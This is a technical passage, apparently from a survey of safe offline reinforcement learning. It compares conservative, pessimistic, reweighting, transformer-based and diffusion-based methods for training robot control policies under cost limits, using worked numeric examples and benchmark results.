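Part of the trouble may lie in the KL divergence itself. Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that it is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. Their subject is the training of language models on human preferences, where a KL penalty holds the model near a reference model. They add a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which rises much faster when an action becomes many times more likely than before. With a KL penalty, the ratio $q/\beta$ grows exponentially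 with the estimated value. With a pure chi-squared penalty of weight $\alpha/2$, it grows only in proportion:

$$\frac{q(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}=\max\left\{0,\;1+\frac{Q(s,a)-\nu(s)}{\alpha}\right\},$$

where $\nu(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the leaky model and the wrong critics, with $\alpha=2$ and the combined value as $Q$, cutting across gets 3.4% instead of 10%, and the true cost is 2.8. The two penalties have different scales, so a stronger KL penalty could do as well in this one case. The chi-squared version is less sensitive to how large the error is, which matters when nobody knows its size.

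### Does weighted regression waste good estimates?

The problems so far come from bad value estimates, but Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that weighted regression also makes poor use of good ones. In more than 15,000 runs, they trained value functions first, then extracted policies from the same values in different ways. AWR's main rival was DDPG+BC, which follows the critic's gradient toward higher-valued actions and penalizes departures from the data. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking task with varied exploratory data and an IQL critic, DDPG+BC scored 191 and AWR scored 99.

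Park and colleagues advise against using AWR at all, for three reasons. First, AWR's actions stay within the range of the recorded actions, whereas DDPG+BC's can go somewhat beyond it. Second, a few recorded steps with very large weights can dominate AWR's training, so it overfits small datasets. Third, because every weight is positive, a flexible network may memorise all the recorded actions and become ordinary behaviour cloning.

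The first reason is an advantage only where the critic's slope is right. On the number line used earlier, going slowly is 1, going fast is 2 and cutting across is 3.5, and the reward critic's estimate rises in a straight line. Suppose a policy maximises estimated reward minus $k$ times the squared distance from the recorded actions, whose average is 1.45. Its best action is $1.45+1/k$. At $k=1$ that is 2.45, faster than any recorded robot, and at $k=0.5$ it is 3.45, which is nearly cutting across. Weighted regression would stay between 1 and 2. The tests by Park and colleagues measured reward alone, with no cost limit, and the largest gains came on the exploratory datasets, where the critic had seen a wide range of actions. Their advice may well be right for such data, but it does not carry over to a record of cautious behaviour with a cost limit.

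Their third reason does apply to safety, because a policy that memorises a record of both safe and unsafe runs also copies the unsafe ones.

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, ask whether several small improvements would work better than one large one. They train a chain of policies in which the first stays near the data and each later one stays near its predecessor. The reference policy therefore changes by design, but only a fixed number of times. With exact exponential weighting and fixed critics, four steps at a temperature of 8 give the same policy as one step at a temperature of 2, because the weights multiply. Any difference must come from the networks, another measure of distance or critics that change between steps.

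Choi and colleagues tested chains of four policies, each anchored to the one before it, on nine simulated movement tasks using TD3+BC, a close relative of DDPG+BC. When the pull towards the data was strong, the chain averaged 69 and the single policy 67. At intermediate strengths the chain scored 80 and the single policy 42, so the chain is much less sensitive to a badly chosen setting. Chains that began with AWR improved on one hopper dataset, but on expert data for two of the robots they collapsed at a setting where a single AWR step still did well. In a separate comparison for TD3+BC, all the later policies were anchored to the first one instead of to their predecessors. This change helped on some tasks and hurt on others, with an average loss of 0.73 points, so the choice of anchor cannot by itself explain the chain's gain.

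## Do deliberately pessimistic value estimates solve it?

A pessimistic method changes the critics' estimates, whereas anchoring the policy to recorded behaviour leaves their errors in place and is meant to keep the policy away from them. The pessimistic method trains the reward critic to underestimate and the cost critic to overestimate wherever data are scarce. If the estimates for cutting across become unfavourable enough, the E-step can sample that action often and still give it little weight.

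### How conservative Q-learning lowers an estimate

Most of these methods build on *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. CQL adds a penalty to the usual Bellman loss:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\right)^2\right].$$

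The first term lowers the values of actions drawn from $\mu$, which is usually the current policy or something close to it. The second raises the values of recorded actions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both. The last term keeps the values of recorded actions near their targets. Levine and colleagues explain that the penalty should therefore mostly lower values outside the data.

If the critic stores a separate entry for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives the size of the change:

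$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

The penalty lowers the value of actions that $\mu$ takes more often than the behaviour policy did, and raises the value of those it takes less often. If 55% of recorded robots went slowly, 44% went fast and 1% cut across, and $\mu$ chooses these actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the penalty lowers the value of cutting across by $9\alpha$ and raises the other two values by about $0.09\alpha$ each.

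In the most common version, $\mu$ adapts to the critic. The first term becomes $\alpha\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, which pushes down each action's estimate in proportion to $\exp Q(s,a)$. With the wrong reward estimates of 4, 6 and 9, about 95% of that push falls on cutting across. Once the estimate for cutting across has dropped to 5, it receives 24% of the push and going fast receives 67%. The Bellman error counteracts the push on going fast because the data contain that action, but nothing counteracts the push on cutting across.

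Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\mu$ equals the policy and $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's average value under the critic is no higher than its true value. Individual actions can still be overrated. For the policy (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), estimates of 2, 5 and 9 average 3.9, below the true average of 4.6, but cutting across still looks best. A second theorem partly addresses this by showing that, with a large enough $\alpha$, each update widens the gap between the average value of recorded actions and that of actions from $\mu$.

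In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, CQL roughly matched earlier methods on data from a single policy and did far better on mixtures. On a half-random, half-expert dataset for a hopping robot, it scored 110.5, against 11.1 for the best alternative. For a two-legged walker, the scores were 91.1 and 2.7. But on one robot-hand dataset, plain behaviour cloning scored 57 and the two versions of CQL about 40. The researchers also compared predicted values with actual returns on three tasks. CQL's predictions were too low, as intended, while the other methods, including one that takes the lowest estimate from several critics, tended to overestimate.

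### Pessimism inside the E-step

VOCE, the method by Guan and colleagues, keeps CVPO's E-step and changes the two critics that feed it. The reward critic minimises the CQL loss, with $\kappa$ in place of $\alpha$:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\left(Q_r-\text{target}\right)^2\right]+\kappa\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_M}\left[Q_r\right]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\left[Q_r\right]\right).$$

The cost critic gets a push in the other direction, with no balancing term for recorded actions:

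$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\left(Q_c-\text{target}\right)^2\right]-\chi\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_R}\left[Q_c\right].$$

Here $\pi_M$ and $\pi_R$ are distributions that supply "unknown" actions, and the weights $\kappa$ and $\chi$ set the degree of pessimism.

In the junction example, the policy is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with $\eta=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$. Suppose the penalties lower the wrong reward estimate for cutting across from 9 to 5 and raise the wrong cost estimate from 1 to 5.

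| Action | $Q_r$ | $Q_c$ | $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ | Exponential weight | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.75 | 0.47 |
| Go fast | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7.39 | 0.48 |
| Cut across | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.49 | 0.06 |

The share of cutting across falls from 55% to about 6%. The true cost falls from 6.6 to 2.9, just under the limit, and the true reward rises from 3.4 to 4.8. Repeating the E-step from the new policy with the same critics reduces the share to 3% and then 2%. With the uncorrected critics, it rose with every update.

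Neither corrected estimate is pessimistic in the strict sense, since the true values are 2 and 10. The correction works because it ranks the action of cutting across below the two recorded actions, which it can do without matching the true values.

The estimate does have to be closer to the true cost if the algorithm chooses its own multiplier. With a trust region of 0.1, the dual function gives $\lambda\approx0.40$ and $\eta\approx1.0$, an improvement on the uncorrected critics, which left $\lambda$ at zero. Under the new $q$, the agent cuts across 4% of the time, and the estimated cost is exactly 3, the whole limit. The true cost is 3.2, because the estimate still counts each act of cutting across at half its true cost. Using the whole limit would be safe only with an estimate of 10 or more.

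### What the proofs cover

Guan and colleagues state how large the weights must be. Let $\xi$ stand for a bound on the sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of relevant entries and differs for reward and cost. Their cost estimate is at least the true cost, with high probability, if for every state and action

$$\chi\ge\xi_c(s,a)\,\frac{\beta(a\mid s)}{\pi_R(a\mid s)}.$$

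The matching condition for reward, with $\kappa$ and $\pi_M$, belongs to a simpler loss that lacks the balancing term. For the loss that VOCE uses, they prove only a bound on the policy's average reward. It holds when $\pi_M$ equals the policy and

$$\kappa\ge\xi_r(s)\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right]\right)^{-1}.$$

So the E-step, which compares single actions, relies on reward estimates that the theorem bounds only on average.

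Both results for single actions also assume that $\pi_M$ and $\pi_R$ propose only actions within the support of the estimated behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues make the same assumption in CQL. Cutting across, the action that caused the trouble, has zero probability in the data, so the proofs do not cover it. In a table, the penalty would raise its estimated cost without limit, because no recorded step pulls the estimate back. In a neural network, the estimate stops rising when further increases would worsen the fit elsewhere, and no theorem establishes whether it has passed 10 by then.

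Keeping $\pi_R$ inside the data penalises familiar actions, which the proof requires, but the method is meant to penalise unfamiliar ones. If $\pi_R$ equals the behaviour policy, the penalty adds $\chi$ to the estimated cost of every recorded action at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, these additions sum to $100\chi$ over a long task, so a weight of $\chi=0.03$ adds 3 to every estimate, which is the whole cost limit at the junction.

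The paper also does not specify whether the next action $a_{t+1}$, whose value appears in its targets, comes from the dataset or from the policy. Using the dataset's actions would keep unseen actions out of the targets, but the critics would then evaluate the behaviour policy. If the policy supplies the actions, errors can still spread to earlier states, and the penalties have to prevent this. The batch in the paper's pseudocode contains no next action, which suggests that the policy supplies it, but the batch also omits the cost, so the list may be incomplete.

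VOCE's M-step, as written, also lacks the trust region that CVPO needed even online.

### How VOCE performed

Guan and colleagues tested VOCE on the Goal and Button tasks, each with the point-shaped robot and the car. The filtered CVPO data came from three stages of its online training, with 40%, 60% or 80% of the runs within the cost limit. Each dataset had ten million steps. They compared VOCE with BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier (BCQ-Lag), C-CRR and COptiDICE, which does not use inference. All results are averages over three random seeds.

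VOCE earned more reward than the other three methods on every task. On the Goal tasks, it also stayed within the cost limit with all three datasets. On the Button tasks, it had difficulty staying within the limit when few of the recorded runs were safe, though its costs were still lower than the other methods'.

Guan and colleagues used their own datasets, and their paper includes no other group's results on them. They say the field had no standard dataset, although they cite the benchmark that Liu and colleagues published the same year. They also criticise CPQ but leave it out of the comparison. Across the three datasets, average reward rises with the share of safe runs, so a better result with 80% safe runs may come from better driving in the data rather than safer driving.

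A separate test held the data-gathering policy fixed and varied the share of safe runs from 50% to 100%. Reward was highest when 70% to 90% of the runs were safe. With only safe runs, reward fell and cost could rise, perhaps because the cost critic had no violations to learn from.

The ablations bear most directly on pessimism. When Guan and colleagues removed it from the reward critic, reward dropped markedly. When they removed it from the cost critic, reward stayed the same or rose, but cost exceeded the limit on some tasks. The junction gives a similar pattern at fixed $\lambda$ and $\eta$:

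| Correction to the estimates for cutting across | Share of cutting across | True reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Cost only | 31% | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Reward only | 14% | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Both | 6% | 4.8 | 2.9 |

Neither ablation removed the inference step, so the experiments leave open how much of VOCE's advantage comes from it.

VOCE is slow to train, taking 3.15 seconds per step, compared with 0.11 for BCQ-Lag, 0.09 for C-CRR and 0.04 for COptiDICE. The 30,000 steps of a Button run take about 26 hours with VOCE and less than one with BCQ-Lag. The two critics account for about four-fifths of each VOCE step, while solving for $\lambda$ and $\eta$ takes less than three milliseconds. Once trained, the policy chooses an action in about 0.3 milliseconds.

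### Weights that fade

VOCE adjusts $\kappa$ and $\chi$ by gradient steps during training, much as other methods adjust $\lambda$. Guan and colleagues plot both weights on the Button task and report that they gradually fall towards zero as the model converges.

This is hard to reconcile with the conditions above, which a weight near zero satisfies only if the sampling error is also near zero. Kumar and colleagues show that more data permit a smaller weight, and ten million steps are a lot of data. But when actions are continuous, almost no exact state-action pair occurs twice, so the count for any single pair stays tiny.

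The condition for reward also becomes stricter as the policy approaches the data. Suppose the recorded robots went slowly 55% of the time and fast 45%, and the sampling error is 0.1. Then $\kappa$ must be at least 0.53 for a policy that goes fast in two runs out of three, and at least 9.9 for one that goes fast half the time. If training brings the policy closer to the data, the required $\kappa$ rises while the actual $\kappa$ falls.

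The practical danger may be smaller than this suggests, because a policy that behaves almost like the recorded robots depends little on extrapolation, and earlier training may already have pushed down the values of unseen actions. But once the weights are near zero, the losses are close to the plain Bellman losses that CVPO used when it failed on recorded data, and the same errors could return. The published runs are too short to rule this out, since 30,000 training steps with 600 recorded steps in each batch amount to fewer than two passes through the data.

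### The same pessimism without inference

*POCE*, a 2024 follow-up by Guan, Shen and colleagues, keeps the pessimistic critics but drops the variational distribution. It handles limits on both the total cost and the cost at any single step, without using a multiplier. If the estimated costs are within both limits, it updates the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy to reduce a cost that is over its limit.

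POCE lowers reward estimates as CQL does but treats cost differently. A generative model learns what recorded actions look like. For an action unlike the recorded ones, the cost critic's target is the highest estimated cost among actions in the same state that resemble the recorded ones. At the junction, cutting across would get a cost of 4, the same as going fast. Going fast then looks better at every $\lambda$ as long as the reward estimate for cutting across is below 6.

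This avoids the runaway estimates an open-ended penalty can produce, but an estimate of 4 is still far below the true cost of 10. Guan and colleagues claim that their operator prevents underestimated costs, but their proofs concern values within the range of the behaviour policy, and an unseen action can be worse than anything in that range.

The POCE experiments use Goal tasks in which costs rise gradually towards the centre of a hazard. The limits are 5 on total cost and 0.8 on the cost of a single step. The table averages results over two robots and three datasets. CPQ-Lag is CPQ with added multipliers.

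| Method | Reward | Total cost | Steps over the single-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 11.78 | 5.74 | 0.19% |
| C-CRR | 11.92 | 5.61 | 0.21% |
| CPQ-Lag | 12.64 | 7.44 | 0.28% |
| POCE | 13.06 | 4.51 | 0.09% |

POCE met the limit on total cost in all six settings, once with an average of exactly 5.00. As in VOCE's ablations, removing the pessimistic reward critic lowered reward, and removing the pessimistic cost critic pushed cost over the limit. POCE has no E-step, so the similar results suggest that pessimism accounts for much of the performance of both methods. A direct comparison would be better evidence, but POCE's tests did not include VOCE.

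### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic critic penalises unfamiliar actions whether they are dangerous or merely rare. Kumar and colleagues show that CQL in effect maximises reward minus $\alpha$ times a measure of distance from the behaviour policy. Suppose that only 5% of the recorded robots at this junction went fast. With $\alpha=1$ and no cost limit, the best policy under that penalty goes fast about 10% of the time and earns 4.2, hardly more than the 4.1 in the data. With $\alpha=0.1$ it goes fast 53% of the time and earns 5.05, but the smaller weight also reduces the penalty on cutting across.

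The distance is the chi-squared divergence. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the same gap between CQL's values and the true ones. In its experiments with mixed random and expert data for two simulated robots, CQL's scores fell as the random share increased. The useful actions were still in the data, but they were rarer, and CQL penalizes rare actions most heavily.

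Under a cost limit, pessimism can also make a solvable problem look impossible. POCE's cost operator, as written, assumes that the policy takes the costliest recorded action at every later step. It therefore estimates a cost of about 3.6 at the start of the ten-step corridor, even for a robot that will go slowly at the junction and whose true cost is 0.9. With a limit of 3, POCE would keep reducing cost and never start improving reward, although a safe policy exists.

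### Pessimism about what happens next

One way to reduce this loss is to be cautious about consequences instead of actions. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, start from a *belief* over the world's dynamics, a probability distribution over the possible rules for what follows each action. Whenever the learner evaluates an action, it draws $N$ candidate rules from the belief, works out the expected future value under each, and keeps the $k$-th lowest:

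$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N}\left[\operatorname*{min}_{i}{}^{(k)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau_i,\,a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]\right].$$

Here $\min^{(k)}$ means the $k$-th smallest value. Suppose five equally likely rules make cutting across worth −1, 2, 5, 7 or 9. The average is 4.4. The lower of two independent draws averages 2.4, and the lowest of five draws averages about 0.2. If going slowly is worth 4 and going fast is worth 6 under every rule, those estimates don't change.

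Guo and colleagues object to methods that subtract a penalty from the reward wherever predictions disagree, because not every disagreement matters. Two rules may disagree about whether an action takes the robot to the left or the right of an empty corridor, even though both positions have the same value. A penalty would discourage the action, while their method leaves its value unchanged. They prove that a larger $N$ makes the values more pessimistic and a larger $k$ makes them less so. They also prove that the procedure amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning under a belief that gives more weight to unfavourable rules. On a standard benchmark, it clearly beat earlier methods in 9 of 18 settings without separate tuning for each task.

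Taking the lowest value among the sampled rules helps only if the belief includes a rule that gives the dangerous action a low value. If every candidate rule gives cutting across a value of 9, the lowest value is 9 no matter how many rules are drawn. The method also has no cost limit, and adding one would require deciding whether the worst-case reward and cost should come from the same rule. If the learner picks the lowest reward and the highest cost separately, it may plan for a world that matches none of the candidate rules.

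### When caution is enough

The strongest case for pessimism comes from experiments with deliberately wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods on movement and manipulation tasks. On many datasets, the policies did well by the true reward, sometimes better than policies trained on it. The policies for the hopping robot also kept it upright for longer, although none of the reward labels gave credit for staying upright.

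Li and colleagues argue that a sufficiently pessimistic method implicitly solves a constrained problem. It behaves as if every step outside the data had a cost of 1 and the limit on total cost were zero. They call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*.

Suppose a robot in the dataset speeds up for five steps and hits a wall on the sixth, and someone deletes the sixth step because it has a cost. The recorded run now ends just before the wall, and the data doesn't show how to continue from there. A pessimistic critic gives every continuation from that point a low value, and bootstrapping carries the low value back through the earlier steps. The policy therefore learns to slow down while other recorded runs still show how to continue. A policy trained by behavior cloning would copy all five steps, since each is in the data.

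The data must also have what Li and colleagues call a *positive bias*, meaning that policies that stay within the data tend to be good. Data from a hopping robot have this bias because a run ends when the robot falls, so longer runs are usually better. The bias was weaker in data from many different policies, where wrong rewards generally gave worse results than true ones. On a running robot whose recorded runs all had the same length, in most cases policies trained on wrong rewards did at best about as well as imitation. More varied data can therefore make a pessimistic method more dependent on correct rewards.

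The choice of method also matters. With wrong rewards, CQL failed almost completely on most of the data for the two-legged walker, while ATAC and PSPI, two methods proven to be pessimistic, generally did well where longer runs were better. One possible reason is that CQL's penalty, as written, applies only in states from which the dataset contains a step, which excludes the state just before the deleted crash. VOCE's reward critic uses the same penalty, so the survival result may not extend to VOCE.

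Li and colleagues prove that if the data cover only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic method will visit only safe states with high probability. They tested this by deleting every step with a cost from a safety benchmark's data and running ATAC and PSPI on the rest, without a cost critic or cost limit. The policies performed about as well as the best specialised method for each task, even though those methods had used all the data. Costs were generally low except on tasks where a robot circles inside a boundary. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

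Other results suggest the opposite. VOCE did worse when trained only on safe runs, and the three imitation-based methods that Xue and colleagues trained on data with almost no violations were mostly unsafe. Such methods may lack the strong pessimism about dead ends that the theorem depends on.

The theorem also concerns safe and unsafe states rather than a limit on average cost. At the junction, a pessimistic learner with zero rewards would avoid cutting across, but nothing would make it choose going slowly over going fast. If it always went fast, its cost would be 4. Deleting every step that has a cost would not help, because going slowly also has one.

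Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, to find out how much of a method's score comes from the data alone. Guan and colleagues did not run this control for VOCE, whose data came from an already trained policy. Li and colleagues also warn that the bias can conflict with what the user wants, so even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour. For example, if supervisors had cut short the slow passages to keep to a timetable, the longest recorded runs would be the fast ones, and pessimism would push the learner towards going fast.

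## How do methods that do not rely on inference compare?

VOCE keeps CVPO's E-step and corrects the estimates that go into it. Many other offline methods drop the E-step but still have to deal with actions that are missing from the dataset. They differ mainly in how they keep these actions out of the policy.

### Reweighting recorded steps

COptiDICE, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2022, never scores an action that is missing from the data. It gives each recorded step a weight, chosen so that the weighted record looks like the experience of a better policy. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)$ the corresponding share in the data. The weight is the ratio $w=d^\pi/d^{\mathcal D}$, and the best weights solve

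$$\max_{w\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[w\,r-\alpha f(w)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[w\,c\right]\le(1-\gamma)\,d.$$

The convex function $f$ penalises weights far from 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $1-\gamma$ converts a limit on the discounted total into a limit on the average.

The weights must also describe a policy that could exist. Otherwise the solver could put all the weight on the rewarding last step of a run and none on the steps that lead there. A *flow condition* prevents this by making the time spent in each state match the time that arrives from the start and from earlier states. With a multiplier $\nu(s)$ for the flow condition and $\lambda$ for the cost limit, the solution is

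$$w(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\;(f')^{-1}\left(\frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\right\},\qquad e=r-\lambda c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\nu(s')\right]-\nu(s).$$

Here $\nu$ acts as a state value and $e$ as an advantage. If $f(w)=(w-1)^2/2$, the weight is $1+e/\alpha$, or zero when that is negative. The positive weights therefore grow linearly with $e$, as they do under the chi-squared penalty described earlier.

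Suppose again that 55% of the recorded robots at the junction went slowly and 45% went fast. The best mixture gives slow steps a weight of 0.61 and fast steps a weight of 1.48, and its weighted cost is exactly 3. A policy network then imitates the weighted steps. COptiDICE also guards against sampling error by applying the limit to an upper bound on the weighted cost.

Later versions of this approach train $\nu$ more stably by using a semi-gradient, which treats $\nu(s')$ as a constant in each update, much as critics treat their targets. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2025) traces failures of cost estimation to this shortcut. The weights then correct the proportions of actions within each state but not how often the policy reaches the state. Suppose only one recorded robot in ten reached the junction, while the new policy always goes there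 and drives fast. The weighted record still counts the junction in one run out of ten, so the estimated cost is 0.4 instead of 4. The paper adds a correction that makes the cost estimate usable again.

COptiDICE's scores are now mostly a historical baseline. In the comparison by *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, COptiDICE exceeded the cost limit on 24 of 38 tasks. *LexiSafe* attributes such failures to inaccurate estimates of the weights.

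### Imitating runs that match a request

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) of Liu and colleagues treats a run as a sequence to predict, as a language model treats text. At each step, its input includes the recent states and actions, the *return-to-go* (the reward still to come in the run) and the *cost-to-go* (the cost still to come). During training, these two numbers come from the recorded run, and the network learns to predict the action that followed. At test time, the user supplies both numbers, so one trained policy can serve many cost limits.

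But a user can request a combination that no run achieved, such as a reward of 6 at a cost of 3. To handle such requests, CDT adds artificial runs to the data. It finds the recorded run with the highest reward within the requested cost, here a slow one, and relabels it with the requested numbers. The network learns to give up reward when it cannot meet both targets. At the junction it goes slowly and gets a reward of 4, because no single run corresponds to the mixture worth $5\tfrac13$.

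Random outcomes cause a worse failure. In the version of the junction where they occur, a slow run always costs 1, while a fast run costs 0 half the time and 8 otherwise. If the user requests a cost of 0, the only matching runs are lucky fast ones, so the most cautious request makes the robot go fast, at an expected cost of 4. The theory in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* therefore assumes a nearly deterministic world.

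That paper's method, QPT, keeps CDT's inputs and artificial runs but adds two critics to the training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\left(a-\pi\right)^2-\alpha_1 Q_r(s,\pi)+\alpha_2 Q_c(s,\pi)\right],$$

where $\pi$ stands for the action the transformer predicts. The first term is imitation, and the other two pull the prediction towards high reward and low cost. This helps the policy to join good stretches of different runs, which pure imitation does poorly. When the policy acts, QPT generates several candidates by varying the requested reward while holding the requested cost fixed. It then takes the candidate with the highest $Q_r$ among those whose $Q_c$ fits within the remaining cost budget.

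The critics evaluate the transformer's own predictions, so they can again extrapolate beyond the data, and only the imitation term limits this. As printed, the cost critic's target also uses the lower of two estimates. Xu and colleagues avoided this in CPQ because it makes actions look safer.

An ablation on the hopping robot's speed-limit task shows what each part contributes. Rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost limit is 1.

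| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.04 | 1.49 |
| With artificial runs | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| With artificial runs and the reward critic | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| With artificial runs and the cost critic | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| With artificial runs and both critics | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Full QPT, including the choice among candidates | 0.88 | 0.45 |

The largest single gain in safety comes from the artificial runs, which CDT already had.

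### Generating familiar actions

FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the limit on expected total cost with a demand that no violation ever occurs. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* uses the same construction. Each state gets a score $h(s)$, which is −1 if the state has no cost and 25 if it has any. The *hazard value* is the worst score ahead under the policy that makes this worst score as low as possible:

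$$V_h(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t).$$

A state is *feasible* if $V_h(s)\le 0$, which means that some policy can avoid every future violation. A hazard critic learns these values from recorded steps, with the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\left\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\right\}.$$

Suppose a robot is approaching a wall too fast to stop. Its current score is −1, but the next state has a hazard value of 25, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the target is about 24.7. The critic therefore learns to flag the safe but infeasible states that PROCO is also designed to detect. $V_h(s')$ is a low expectile of the hazard values of recorded actions, much as implicit Q-learning uses a high expectile for reward, so the target doesn't depend on unseen actions.

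FISOR's policy is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in many small steps to produce an action. It can reproduce two different behaviours, such as passing a pedestrian on the left or on the right, without averaging them. FISOR trains it to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to high-reward actions in feasible states and to low-hazard actions elsewhere.

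This construction works poorly for the junction. Going slowly and going fast both have a cost. If every run incurs some of that cost, both options get a hazard value of 25, so FISOR does not favor the slower one on safety grounds. Training does not use the cost limit of 3.

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of network that CPQ uses to detect unfamiliar actions. Their method, LSPC, trains it to reconstruct recorded actions with the weight

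$$\exp\left(k\left[V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a)\right]\right),$$

so actions with a low estimated cost dominate. With $k=1$ at the junction, fast actions fall from 45% of the data to about 4% of what the network generates. Codes near zero correspond to the most typical of these low-cost actions, so LSPC restricts the code to a small range around zero. A second network then picks a code within that range, with training weights that favour reward.

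Like FISOR, LSPC trains the same policy whatever the cost limit is. The user adjusts how cautious the policy is by changing the width of the permitted range. LSPC-S, a version without the reward stage, is meant for cases where safety matters most. In tests by Koirala and colleagues, it earned less reward than the full version. It was also less safe on the walking robot's speed-limit task, with a cost of 1.28 times the limit, compared with 0.02 times for the full version.

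DRCORL, by Guo, Zheng and colleagues, uses a diffusion model only during training. The diffusion model learns the recorded behaviour, and DRCORL then trains a simpler policy that acts faster, with a penalty for departing from that behaviour. It balances reward and cost by adjusting their gradients according to how safe the policy currently appears.

### Separating safety from reward

A Lagrangian method trades the two critics against each other on every step. FOCAL, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, uses only one of them at a time. Let $\hat a$ be the action that its autoencoder generates for a recorded action $a$. The training loss contains

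$$\begin{cases}\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r\,Q_r(s,\hat a)&\text{if the recorded step looks feasible,}\\[2pt]\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h\,Q_h(s,\hat a)&\text{if it looks infeasible,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_h$ is the hazard critic and $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_h$ are step sizes. FOCAL skips unsafe actions in feasible states, as well as steps for which the hazard estimates contradict each other. When the robot acts, FOCAL generates 16 candidates, with less variety near danger. It rejects those with a positive hazard estimate and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the lowest hazard.

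The paper objects to exponential weights because, as in CVPO's E-step, even critic errors that average zero inflate the weights on average. FOCAL instead follows the critic's gradient, and the variance of its updates grows only in proportion to the variance of the critic's errors. When exponential weights replaced this update on two tasks, cost fluctuated more and crossed the limit several times during training, even though the implementation capped the weights.

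Following a gradient can also lead to actions outside the recorded data. The paper proves a bound on how far the training target can move from the data, but the bound does not apply to the actions the robot takes. The hazard critic also makes mistakes. On three tasks with violations, it classified the action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps before or at a violation.

*LexiSafe* first minimises cost, then maximises reward among policies within the cost limit, staying close to the data throughout. At the junction, minimising cost leads to going slowly, which has a cost of 1, so the limit can be met. The second stage then maximises reward over all policies with a cost of at most 3, which gives the mixture with a reward of $5\tfrac13$. In this exact form, the solution is the same as for the ordinary constrained problem, and the order of the stages affects only how training reaches it.

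The printed algorithm follows this order less strictly. In every round, it updates the same network once to lower cost and then once to raise reward, so the second update can undo the first. A multiplier is meant to prevent this, but the paper suggests estimating the policy's cost from a random batch of the data, which gives the cost of the recorded robots' behavior rather than the new policy's. With 55% slow and 45% fast passages, the estimate is 2.35, so the multiplier would fall to zero even if the new policy always went fast.

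The priorities are more useful when there are several kinds of cost. In a driving simulator, the method first reduced crashes, then reduced speeding, and then raised reward. It also followed the priorities when speeding was ranked first. A baseline that subtracted weighted costs from the reward was unsatisfactory at every crash weight tested, up to 5,000.

### The shared benchmark

Recent papers mostly test on DSRL, the benchmark by Liu, Guo and colleagues. Its data come from policies trained under a range of cost limits and include both safe and unsafe runs. Of its 38 tasks, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, where robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects, circle or run under a speed limit. Eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run or circle. The other nine are MetaDrive driving tasks, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three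 levels of traffic.

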